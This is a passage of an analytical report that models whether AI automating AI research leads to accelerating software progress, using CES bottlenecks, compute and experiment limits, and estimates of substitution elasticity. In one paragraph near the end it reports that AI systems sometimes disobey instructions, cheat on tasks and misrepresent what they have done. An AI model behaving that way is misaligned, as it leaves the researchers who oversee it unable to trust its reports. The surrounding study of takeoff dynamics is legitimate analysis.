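| More capable AI earns money for training compute and data, which make AI more capable | ε(Y,C) × [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)] |
| More capable AI earns money for research compute, which improves software | ε(Y,C) × ε(C,A) × [ε(Ȧ,E) + ε(Ȧ,K)] ÷ [1 − ε(Ȧ,A)] |

The condition is much simpler for the running example, which leaves out data and experiment compute. Let v be the percentage by which revenue rises when software improves by 1%, and suppose that 1% more training compute raises capability as much as 1% better software does. Growth then accelerates if

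r × f + v + r × f × v > 1

| Automated share (f) | Revenue response (v) needed when r = 1.25 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% |
| 0.25 | 0.52% |
| 0.5 | 0.23% |
| 0.7 | 0.07% |

Growth accelerates without the revenue loop only if AI does more than 80% of the tasks, but with the loop, half the tasks are enough if every 1% improvement in software raises revenue by 0.23%. This is a weaker kind of acceleration than the self-sustaining kind defined earlier, because physical compute is no longer fixed.

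To estimate v roughly, Cunningham and colleagues cite revenue growth of around 3× a year at AI companies. In the illustration at the start, effective compute grows about 12× a year. If better AI caused all of the revenue growth, v would be ln 3 ÷ ln 12, or about 0.44. That would be enough at 50% automation but not at 25%. The true value of v is probably lower, because revenue also grows when more firms hear about a product or learn to use it.

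For the economy as a whole, v is probably much lower still. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The distinction also matters for chips, because a single company can spend its extra revenue on them without raising their price much, but the whole industry can't.

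The condition assumes that a 1% rise in revenue leads to 1% more new compute every year, but investors pay for much of the compute long before the revenue arrives. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. In the second quarter of 2026, however, its revenue was up 1,368% on a year earlier, while its compute costs were up 300%. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) also reports the company's first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion.

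The revenue loop is also slower, which is one reason Cunningham and colleagues leave it out when they apply their model to data. Better software can run on existing chips immediately, but new capacity takes longer. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys it 12 to 18 months ahead. In the example with half the tasks automated and a constant share, software improves 2.7- to 4.5-fold over those 12 to 18 months. Investors' money can shorten the wait for revenue, but companies still have to wait for data centres.

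Buying so far ahead also commits Anthropic to future payments. Anthropic redacted the total in its filing, and outside estimates differ in what they include. International Business Times cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, with about 80% of it due whether or not the company uses the capacity. If revenue fell short of these payments, Anthropic would have a strong reason to move chips from research to paying customers. The share of compute going to research would then fall just as the growth of physical compute slowed.

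## When the remaining human tasks hold back progress

In the formulas so far, AI labour can make up for any shortage of people. In the Cobb-Douglas form with half the tasks automated, a millionfold increase in AI labour multiplies research input by a thousand, even though people do the other half no faster than before. That is hard to believe of a real research group, because if AI writes all the code and people decide what to build, extra code soon stops helping.

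### Tasks that complement one another

Economists often allow for this with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily output on one task can replace output on another. If people and AI each spread their effort evenly over their own tasks, research input is

I = [(1 − f) × (L/(1 − f))^ρ + f × (C/f)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

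This is a kind of average of human effort per task and AI effort per task. As σ approaches 1, it becomes the Cobb-Douglas formula. When σ is below 1, tasks complement one another and ρ is negative. A very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so when AI effort is plentiful, its term in the sum is negligible and human effort determines the result. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of Davidson's simulation is three CES functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research.

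The company from the earlier example has 1,000 researchers and AI labour equivalent to 100,000, and AI does half the tasks.

| σ | Research input | Importance of AI tasks | Research input with ten times the AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 20,000 | 50% | 63,000 |
| 0.7 | 7,400 | 12% | 9,000 |
| 0.5 | 3,960 | 1% | 3,996 |
| Near 0 | 2,000 | 0% | 2,000 |

At a σ of 0.5, the uplift is about 4 instead of 20, and ten times as much AI labour raises research input by less than 1%. The automated share f is 50% in every row because its weights come from a fixed base year, but the importance of the AI tasks (m) falls from 50% to 1%. The importance of the human tasks rises to 99%, so 1% more human labour raises research input by 0.99%.

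The value of σ for AI research is a guess, because, as Chan and colleagues say, data are lacking on how strongly hard-to-automate tasks might constrain progress. For the wider economy, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, take σ to be well below 1. They cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, which is a related but different quantity. They also point out that substitution gets easier once firms can change which tasks they automate, so σ applies only while f is fixed.

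### The ceiling on research input

If AI labour keeps growing and f doesn't, the AI term in the CES formula shrinks to nothing. What remains is

highest possible I = L × (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

The table gives this ceiling as a multiple of what the same people would achieve without AI.

| Automated share (f) | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
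| 0.75 | 4 | 16 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 2,200 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | 4.6 million |

With σ near 0, the ceiling is 1/(1 − f). This is Amdahl's law from computer science. If a program spends half its running time on steps that extra processors can't speed up, adding processors can't make it more than twice as fast. When σ is this low, a research group gains only by moving people to the tasks that AI can't do. With a higher σ, abundant output on the automated tasks also makes up for some of the shortage on the others, and the ceiling rises steeply.

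Davidson's model of the whole economy has a similar limit. According to a note in the *Takeoff speeds report*, even infinite cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed fixed.

A feedback loop that is going to stall at 90% automation could still look explosive for a year or two, because a ceiling on research input can leave room for a lot of software progress. In an earlier example, a field with 2,000 researchers, 10,000 researcher-years of accumulated work and an r of 1.2 was improving software by 24% a year. If AI suddenly took over 90% of tasks there, with a σ of 0.5 and plenty of AI labour, yearly research input would jump a hundredfold, to the equivalent of 200,000 people, and stay there. If researchers never duplicated each other's work, software would improve 39-fold in the first year, 2.2-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the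 third. After about five years, it would be growing more slowly than the original 24% a year. With Forethought's λ of 0.6, which allows for some duplication, software would improve eightfold in the first year.

### How fast automation has to advance

The ceiling only binds if f stops rising. To see how fast f must rise, compare the importance of the AI tasks with that of the human tasks:

m/(1 − m) = (f/(1 − f))^(1/σ) × (C/L)^(−(1 − σ)/σ)

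More automation raises this ratio and more AI labour per person lowers it. The two effects cancel when

growth of f/(1 − f) = (1 − σ) × (growth of C − growth of L)

Suppose AI does half the tasks and AI labour then grows tenfold relative to human labour. For the importance of AI's tasks to stay constant, its share of tasks, f, has to rise from 0.5 to 0.67 if σ is 0.7, or to 0.76 if σ is 0.5.

At the growth rates used earlier for leading companies, AI labour grows by 229% a year and staff by 86%, a gap of 143 percentage points. Starting from 50%, the automated share would then need to reach 61% after one year and 78% after three if σ is 0.7, or 67% and 90% if σ is 0.5. If automation falls behind this pace, each further increase in AI labour contributes less. Davidson acknowledges in a note to the *Takeoff speeds report* that, under CES, his argument that growth keeps speeding up as AI takes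 over more tasks can fail unless automation is quick enough.

Complementarity also raises the share of tasks AI must do before it adds more to growth than hiring does. Davidson roughly adjusted this threshold from 25% to 35%. In the same note, he raises the possibility that ρ is −0.5 (σ = 0.67). With that value and his 2023 growth rates, the threshold is 35% if AI puts about 4.6 times as much effort into each task as people do, and 71% if it puts in 100 times as much. Both thresholds would be lower if the calculation included the gain from switching tasks.

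Now close the loop, with people and chips fixed. If f is constant too, research input can never pass its ceiling, so growth can't keep accelerating however high r is. Everything depends on better software raising f. Under CES, tasks that switch from people to AI add

rise in f × [(1 − m)/(1 − f) − m/f] ÷ (1 − σ)

to the growth of research input. The next table repeats the earlier calculation with this term. It assumes an r of 1.25, a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute between AI that does 20% of tasks and AI that does all of them, and 100 times as much AI effort per task as human effort. Growth accelerates when each doubling of software brings more than 0.8 doublings of research input.

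| σ | Doublings of research input per doubling of software, at f = 0.5 | At f = 0.9 | Share at which growth accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 1.66 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.66 | 78% |
| Near 0 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 89% |

Complementarity between tasks delays the acceleration, but unless σ is close to 0, it also makes the acceleration sharper as automation nears 100%. When people do only 10% of the tasks, automating one more percentage point of the tasks lets them put about 11% more effort into each one they keep, and those remaining tasks limit overall progress. Slow progress at 50% automation would therefore be poor evidence that the feedback is weak at 90%.

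### What might stay with people

The argument for a stall depends on AI being unable to take over some tasks for a long time. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of AI agents that help with only some parts of research because they lack "taste", the sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Ord's point about work that a computer can't check also applies to taste, because the value of a research direction may become clear only years later, which leaves little signal for training.

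The need for people to check AI's work could also hold back progress. If checking a result takes a person a tenth as long as producing it by hand, people who only check can approve at most ten times as many results as they used to produce. Faster AI would not raise that limit, but more trustworthy AI would, because people could check only a sample of the results.

Automation may also create human work. In the CES model, new tasks for people lower f and therefore the ceiling. With a σ of 0.5 and 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling is 100 times the human level. If supervising AI systems doubles the human share of tasks to 20%, the ceiling falls to 25 times the human level. Jones and Tonetti point out more generally that adding new tasks could easily reduce output when tasks are complements. They avoid the problem by keeping a fixed list of tasks and treating inventions as new ways to do old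 ones, much as Davidson does.

An average like f can hide all of this. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue that when tasks are complements, indices that add up the automation risk of separate tasks overstate how many workers AI will displace. In their model, the outcome depends on which tasks are the bottlenecks and how automation changes the time people spend on them. Automating part of a job can raise workers' pay because it makes the bottleneck tasks more valuable. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together or not at all, even when the technology improves smoothly. That would fit Davidson's inference that f may stay low for a long time and then jump.

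The best historical evidence comes from the wider economy. Jones and Tonetti studied American industries over several decades and found that machines' productivity on a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. They then estimated how much the economy would have grown if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines, people and everything else improved at their actual rates. In the private business sector, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) up to 2023 would not have happened. Better machines would have added little growth if firms hadn't also used them for more tasks.

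If the numbers are right, they strongly support the CES picture, but the paper is preliminary. Jones and Tonetti identified which tasks firms had automated in each period by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they themselves call "heroic". Their history also differs from AI research in how much automating a task helps at first. In their model, a firm switches a task to machines when machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. In Davidson's model, AI is usually cheap to run before it can do a task, so the switch immediately brings a large jump in effort.

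Jones and Tonetti's projections show how long the remaining human tasks could hold back economic growth. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and incomes become infinite around 2060. Growth accelerates in both because automation helps produce ideas that lead to more automation, but it explodes only after the last human tasks are automated.

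### Automation that is fast enough

One can doubt that progress will stall and still accept that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth as long as tasks are automated fast enough. In their simulation, based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. The general result is more useful for judging whether progress will stall, because the simulation assumes that AI has already taken over every task in software research.

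If the human share of tasks shrinks by a constant percentage with each doubling of software, as in Tadepalli's model, the CES formula gives the rate needed to sustain acceleration. Once AI does most of the work, growth with people and chips fixed keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and the human share shrinks faster than software^(−(1 − σ)/r). With an r of 1.25, each doubling of software must remove about 15% of the remaining human tasks if σ is 0.7, 24% if it is 0.5 and 43% if it is near 0. Automation is never complete in this case, but the ceiling that the remaining human tasks put on research speed keeps rising ahead of the research.

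This condition doesn't look very demanding. If each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, as Tadepalli estimated, a doubling of software has to lengthen the time horizon by only 23% to remove 24% of the human tasks. But his method doesn't fit the tasks most likely to cause a stall.

Recent automation has been far faster than the constant-importance formula requires. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The ratio f/(1 − f) so grew about 35-fold in five months, whereas at recent growth rates and a σ of 0.5 it needed to grow by only about 35%. Extrapolating this would be a mistake, because the share started close to zero and companies presumably automate the easiest work first. The figures also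 count the work Anthropic does now, rather than tasks weighted by their value in a base year.

Another argument against a stall is that quantity might replace judgement. A group with poor taste could try every plausible idea and keep the ones that work. In the model, this amounts to a higher σ. It also takes far more experiments, and so more compute.

### Spurts from improving one part of the software

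A bottleneck can also lie in the software itself. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary parts, of which AI helps to improve only the second. If the compute costs of the two parts add up, total efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each part:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

In the table, the second part starts out using 90% of the compute, and only that part improves. Growth in total efficiency accelerates by itself only if a 1% improvement in the second part speeds up further work on that part by more than the percentage in the last column.

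| Efficiency of second part | Total efficiency | Second part's share of compute | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 47% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 8% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% | 2.0% |

The first tenfold improvement in the second part makes the whole system more than five times as efficient. The next multiplies efficiency by another 1.7, and the third raises it by only 8%. The feedback also weakens, because smaller gains in overall efficiency do less to make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of "growth spurt", which stalls unless AI also starts to speed up work on the first part. A spurt can also end because the improved part reaches its own natural limit.

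Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking a result takes few resources. For example, a short test shows whether a change makes a finished model run faster. Checking also takes few resources in elicitation, which means getting better performance out of an existing model. New network designs are harder because it takes a lot of resources to find out whether one is better. If Cunningham and colleagues are right, AI will at first mostly improve running efficiency. This would let the same chips run more AI researchers, but by the CES formula, more AI researchers help little when human tasks hold back progress.

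Software progress could also accelerate without AI improving as fast at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call capabilities that help improve algorithms "narrow" and those that produce economic value "broad". Their condition for broad capabilities to accelerate too includes an extra term for how quickly the effect of better software on those capabilities strengthens or fades as software improves. This term could be negative if current methods are enough to surpass people at optimising algorithms but not at other practical work. They think this is plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

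They admit that the division is too sharp. Faster progress on easily checked tasks would probably reach much of mathematics and programming too, and might eventually extend to work that is harder to check. The division also matters for whether research stalls, because if choosing research directions depends on broad capabilities, narrow progress would speed up the automated tasks but leave that choice to people.

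### Research tasks that AI still fails at

Chan and colleagues say that nobody has the data to tell which tasks will remain hard to automate. The clearest failure they report is in debugging. GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. This suggests that the tasks that remain hard aren't only matters of research taste, since debugging is close to programming and its results are usually easy to check, which are reasons to expect AI to master it early. The result doesn't show how much research time such bugs take up, which is the figure needed for the growth model.

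Chan and colleagues report that AI systems also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. These failures matter more for the model than ordinary wrong answers because a researcher who can't trust an AI system's account of its own experiment has to check the experiment. Checking then remains a human task even where AI does the rest of the work well.

AI already does some of the work that requires research taste, which people usually name as the last human task. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems, in some situations, predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. In another case, AI systems working autonomously solved a problem in AI safety research better than human experts did. An automated pipeline has also generated ideas, run the experiments and written a paper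 that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. This evidence is limited, because workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference, and predicting which of several given ideas will work is easier than coming up with the right one.

Company accounts could provide a better test than any list of failures, because under CES, too, an efficient company spends more on the inputs that matter more. If human tasks were becoming the bottleneck, spending on AI researchers would fall relative to human salaries even as the number of AI researchers rose. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that this wasn't happening in the first half of 2026. But that figure covers only coding, and outsiders can't compare AI spending with salaries without salary figures.

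## When experiments, data or training time hold back progress

Even if AI did all the thinking in AI research, its ideas would still need testing. Researchers can rarely work out on paper whether a change to a model will help, so they train models with and without the change and compare the results. These tests use experiment compute, which is the physical compute for trying out ideas and is separate from the compute that runs AI researchers. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but it doesn't add chips for their experiments.

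Davidson describes the resulting objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Extra researchers can design and choose experiments better, but only up to a point, after which progress depends on how many experiments the chips can run. Ideas also get harder to find, so each further gain takes more experiments, and progress slows if the stock of chips is fixed.

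### A fixed supply of experiments

The CES formula from the previous section fits this problem too. The two inputs are now research labour (human and AI together) and experiment compute, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. If 1% more of either input helps equally at the start, research input is

I = [½ × labour^ρ + ½ × (experiment compute)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows how far research input rises when labour grows and experiment compute doesn't.

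| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

For a given σ, these ceilings are half as high as the earlier ones for half-automated research. In the earlier case, people could leave the automated tasks and double their effort on the rest, but automating the thinking frees no chips for experiments. A company could move some chips from running AI researchers to running experiments, but experiments already take most of its research compute, so the gain would be small.

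*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out when software growth becomes explosive if AI can fully replace human researchers and the supply of chips is fixed. In this report's notation, where r covers all research inputs together, the condition is as follows.

| Labour and experiment compute | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Easy to substitute (σ above 1) | r > 1 |
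| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | r × labour's exponent > 1 |
| Hard to substitute (σ below 1) | β < 0 |

If labour's exponent is one half, the middle row requires an r above 2. The last row requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed staff of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So the possibility of an explosion depends heavily on whether σ is above or below 1.

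### Estimating σ from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the way AI companies responded to changing prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that keeps its costs down uses more compute per employee, and it shifts further if compute replaces labour easily. Their equation is

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. With a σ of 2, the company uses four times as much compute per employee, and compute takes a larger share of its budget. With a σ of 0.5, it uses only 1.4 times as much, and compute's share of the budget falls.

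The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. There are only 27 yearly observations, because Anthropic enters the data in 2022 and DeepSeek in 2023. Staff numbers include people who aren't researchers. Wages come from company accounts where these exist and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and similar sources. The weakest variable is research compute, which companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu assume it was a third of Epoch AI's estimate of training compute at every company in every year. They take this ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

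They also estimate a second version, because research on larger models may need larger experiments. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here training compute stands for the size of the company's largest models. The factor x allows for learning from smaller tests. If a test a thousandth the size of a full training run is informative enough, x is 1,000. As long as x stays constant, its value doesn't affect the estimate of σ.

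The two versions give opposite answers. The table shows the main estimates and several checks, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | σ between labour and compute | σ between labour and near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
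| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

A σ of 2.58 means that labour can easily replace compute. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also rises. Whitfill and Wu also calculate Monte Carlo standard errors, which are 0.66 for the first estimate and 0.42 for the second. With an error of 0.42, the second estimate is compatible with any σ up to about 0.7.

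The reversal comes from changes in prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a larger share of their budgets on it, which suggests that compute can replace labour. But their largest training runs grew even faster than compute got cheaper. If the price of compute halves while the largest run becomes ten times bigger, a test at the scale of that run costs five times as much. Measured by the cost of such tests, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, as companies do when they can't do without an input.

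Both versions have serious weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu call the results of all their checks qualitatively similar, but changing the compute prices moves the first estimate of σ across 1, from 2.58 to 0.89. With data from 2020 only, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a σ below 1. Adding training compute to the equation should also leave a correct estimate unchanged, but it changes the first version's estimate. This doesn't prove that the second version is right, because an extra variable can make a wrong equation worse.

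The assumption about research compute is a bigger problem for the second version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs under study, never changes. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation fits the data almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). The ratio is also doubtful. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, which implies that research compute was about nine times training compute, not a third of it. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

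Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They would like AI companies to give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare the results. Since this would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Whether better algorithms make experiments cheaper

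Better software might increase the number of experiments as well as the number of AI researchers. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train two test models of a given capability with the compute previously needed for one. Forethought argues that this undermines the whole objection, because the number of experiments is no longer fixed. In the growth law, labour and experiments would then both rise in proportion to the software level, so research input would rise at the same rate whatever the value of σ. Growth would accelerate if r for all inputs together were above 1.

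Whitfill and Wu explain in a note why this doesn't work for near-frontier experiments. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments, each using 1% as much compute as its largest training run. After its software becomes twice as efficient, it can run 200 experiments at the old level of capability. But its largest run now produces a model that would have taken twice the compute before. An experiment at 1% of this new level takes as much physical compute as the old ones did, so the company can still run only 100. The efficiency gain cancels out because it raises the effective compute of the experiments and of the largest run by the same factor.

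The company could avoid this if it stopped trying to make its best model more capable. It could then use every efficiency gain to reach the same capability with less compute, and run ever more experiments and AI researchers at that level. This would be what Ord calls a labour explosion, at least until the company used its larger workforce to build a better model.

Forethought also argues that near-frontier experiments can't have been a tight constraint in the past. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run significantly fewer of these experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. The fall may have been smaller at the leading companies, which could raise their experiment budgets along with their training budgets. But even a constant number of experiments is hard to reconcile with a σ near zero.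 When ideas get harder to find, steady progress needs growing research input, and at a σ of zero, research input can't grow faster than the number of experiments. The remaining explanation is that researchers got better at learning from small tests, in which case AI might improve on this further.

### The figure from manufacturing

Before Whitfill and Wu's study, the debate relied on data from factories. Epoch AI, as quoted by Forethought, cited Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI argued that a value this low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold, though it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

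Davidson wasn't sure how Epoch AI had arrived at this limit. His own reconstruction uses the ceiling on research input, which at a σ of about 0.7 makes progress at most six times as fast as today. The growth law gives another way to check the claim. Suppose AI does all the research, and AI labour starts at the level of today's human labour and then grows in proportion to the software level. As AI labour becomes plentiful relative to experiments, its importance falls. Growth stops accelerating once software has improved by a factor of

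(2r − 1)^(σ/(1 − σ))

where r is the initial return to labour alone.

| Initial r for labour alone | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 29 |
| 1.89 | 13 | 166 | 28,000 |

If the manufacturing figure for σ holds for AI research, Epoch AI's claim is about right, even with Ho and Whitfill's high estimate of 1.89 for language models. But a modest increase in σ changes the result a lot, so the dispute depends on whether manufacturing is a good guide to AI research.

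Davidson gives several reasons why these studies are a poor guide to a software explosion. They compare labour-to-capital ratios that differ by a factor of about two, while a software explosion would change the ratio by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one instead of the median one. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but unlike the studies, they are specifically about AI research.

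Studies over longer periods also tend to find a higher σ. One explanation, which Davidson takes from the economist Charles Jones, is that firms must reorganise production before they can make good use of a sudden influx of workers. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. In principle, they could even do without experiment compute by calculating a test model's output in their heads, but they run on chips themselves and would need far more of them than the experiment would. Finding a better way to organise research may also take experiments.

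Davidson gives more weight to two other reasons. The first is that the low ceilings seem implausible to him. The economic estimates he knows of imply that even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only 2 to 100 times. He thinks the true limit is above 10 and probably above 30, because a company with unlimited labour could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of its code. A washing-machine factory would gain much less from extra thought. He bases this view partly on conversations with AI researchers, and acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. The second reason, which he ranks as roughly the most important, is that AI can improve in several ways, some of which don't need compute-heavy experiments, and an explosion needs only one of those to work.

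The manufacturing figure also fits poorly with history when applied to raw compute. The formula treats both inputs alike, so unlimited compute with a fixed staff could also speed up progress at most sixfold. According to an estimate that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites, the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1× a year, which is more than a millionfold in a decade. Staff numbers have grown far more slowly. If σ were 0.7, companies should by now have little use for more compute, yet they still can't get enough. The sceptic's best answer is to count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, because their number has not grown this fast.

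Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He says the exact value in this range matters little at first but a lot later. In the first table in this section, the results for the two ends of the range already differ threefold when labour has grown 1,000-fold, and sixteenfold when it has grown 100,000-fold. Davidson tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

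### Progress that depends on scale

Compute may also limit software progress through the size of training runs, independently of the number of experiments. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so their gains stop increasing if training runs stop growing.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, researchers tried to find out which innovations were responsible by changing one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the network represents word order, and measuring how much compute it took to reach the same performance. Most of these changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, gave 21.7×, but together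 the changes produced only 7.9×. The researchers estimated that other innovations from the literature add less than another factor of ten, which leaves most of the 22,000× unexplained at small scale.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, reaching an extrapolated 77× or so at the compute levels of 2017. A modern Transformer's advantage over an early one stayed about the same at every size. The other improvement that depended on scale was a correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule put too little weight on data. The 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, which increases model size and data in equal proportion, gives an advantage that grows with the size of the training run.

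Together, the two changes make up 88% of the progress that the revised paper can account for, on a logarithmic scale. The revised total is 3,360×, compared with the 6,930× that Tadepalli took from the paper. Training runs used about four times as much compute each year, which makes progress after the switch to the Transformer look rapid and steady when the baseline is an LSTM, but that part of the progress disappears when the baseline is an early Transformer.

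Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses a different set of figures from the paper to compare progress with growing and with fixed compute. Since 2017, efficiency improved 21,400-fold as training runs grew, but would have improved only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Fixing compute lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13, and almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer.

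These results cover only pre-training and come from small models, with at most 29 million adjustable numbers, and long extrapolations from them. The true dependence on scale could be stronger. The paper treats mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, as a twofold gain at any scale. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7× and 20× at much larger scales, and these gains grew with compute. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers needs large models, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes. No study has measured this cleanly.

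Kaplan's rule also shows the risk of relying on small experiments. Later studies traced the error partly to the small size of the models that Kaplan and colleagues tested, a range in which the two rules performed about equally well. AI researchers who could run only small tests might make the same kind of mistake. Small tests would be enough for many other innovations, which worked equally well at every size in the experiments.

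### A stall with fixed training compute

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what dependence on scale could do to the loop. The usual model sets capability equal to A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Their alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms help only if the training run is large enough to make use of them.

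| | A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Both double | 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Only algorithms double | 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Only algorithms improve tenfold | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

With T fixed at 100, capability can never exceed 100², or 10,000, however much research AI does. But as long as algorithms and compute grow together, the two models give identical results. Researchers usually estimate A by dividing capability by training compute, so they would see steady algorithmic progress in both models. The models differ only when compute stops growing, the case that studies of the software loop consider, so high past estimates of r can't rule out such a stall.

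Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why past progress may understate what is possible with fixed compute. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they knew that runs would keep growing. They had little reason to look for algorithms that make the most of small runs, although some academic groups with few chips do so. If AI had to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips, it could direct its research towards algorithms for that scale.

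Forethought adds that dependence on scale could even make an explosion more likely. If larger training runs make new algorithms possible, a feedback loop that starts when runs use 10^32 FLOP may produce many improvements that don't exist at 10^27 FLOP. The amount of compute available when AI takes over research might then matter as much as its later growth. But nobody knows how many useful algorithms each new scale makes possible.

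### Limits on data

A model's capability also depends on its training data, and AI labour may not be able to supply enough of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's claim that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", and Ho holds a similar view.

Some kinds of data limit the loop more than others. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text gives a one-time boost, because a company can remove the bad text only once. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper Forethought mentions, claims that filtering helps small training runs but harms large enough ones. Post-training data are easier to expand, because companies can pay for more and AI could help build the practice problems and simulated environments that models learn from.

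AI can probably do this most easily for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. More AI researchers can't get results much faster when those results depend on customers or physical experiments. A shortage of such data might hold back AI in other fields without slowing AI research itself.

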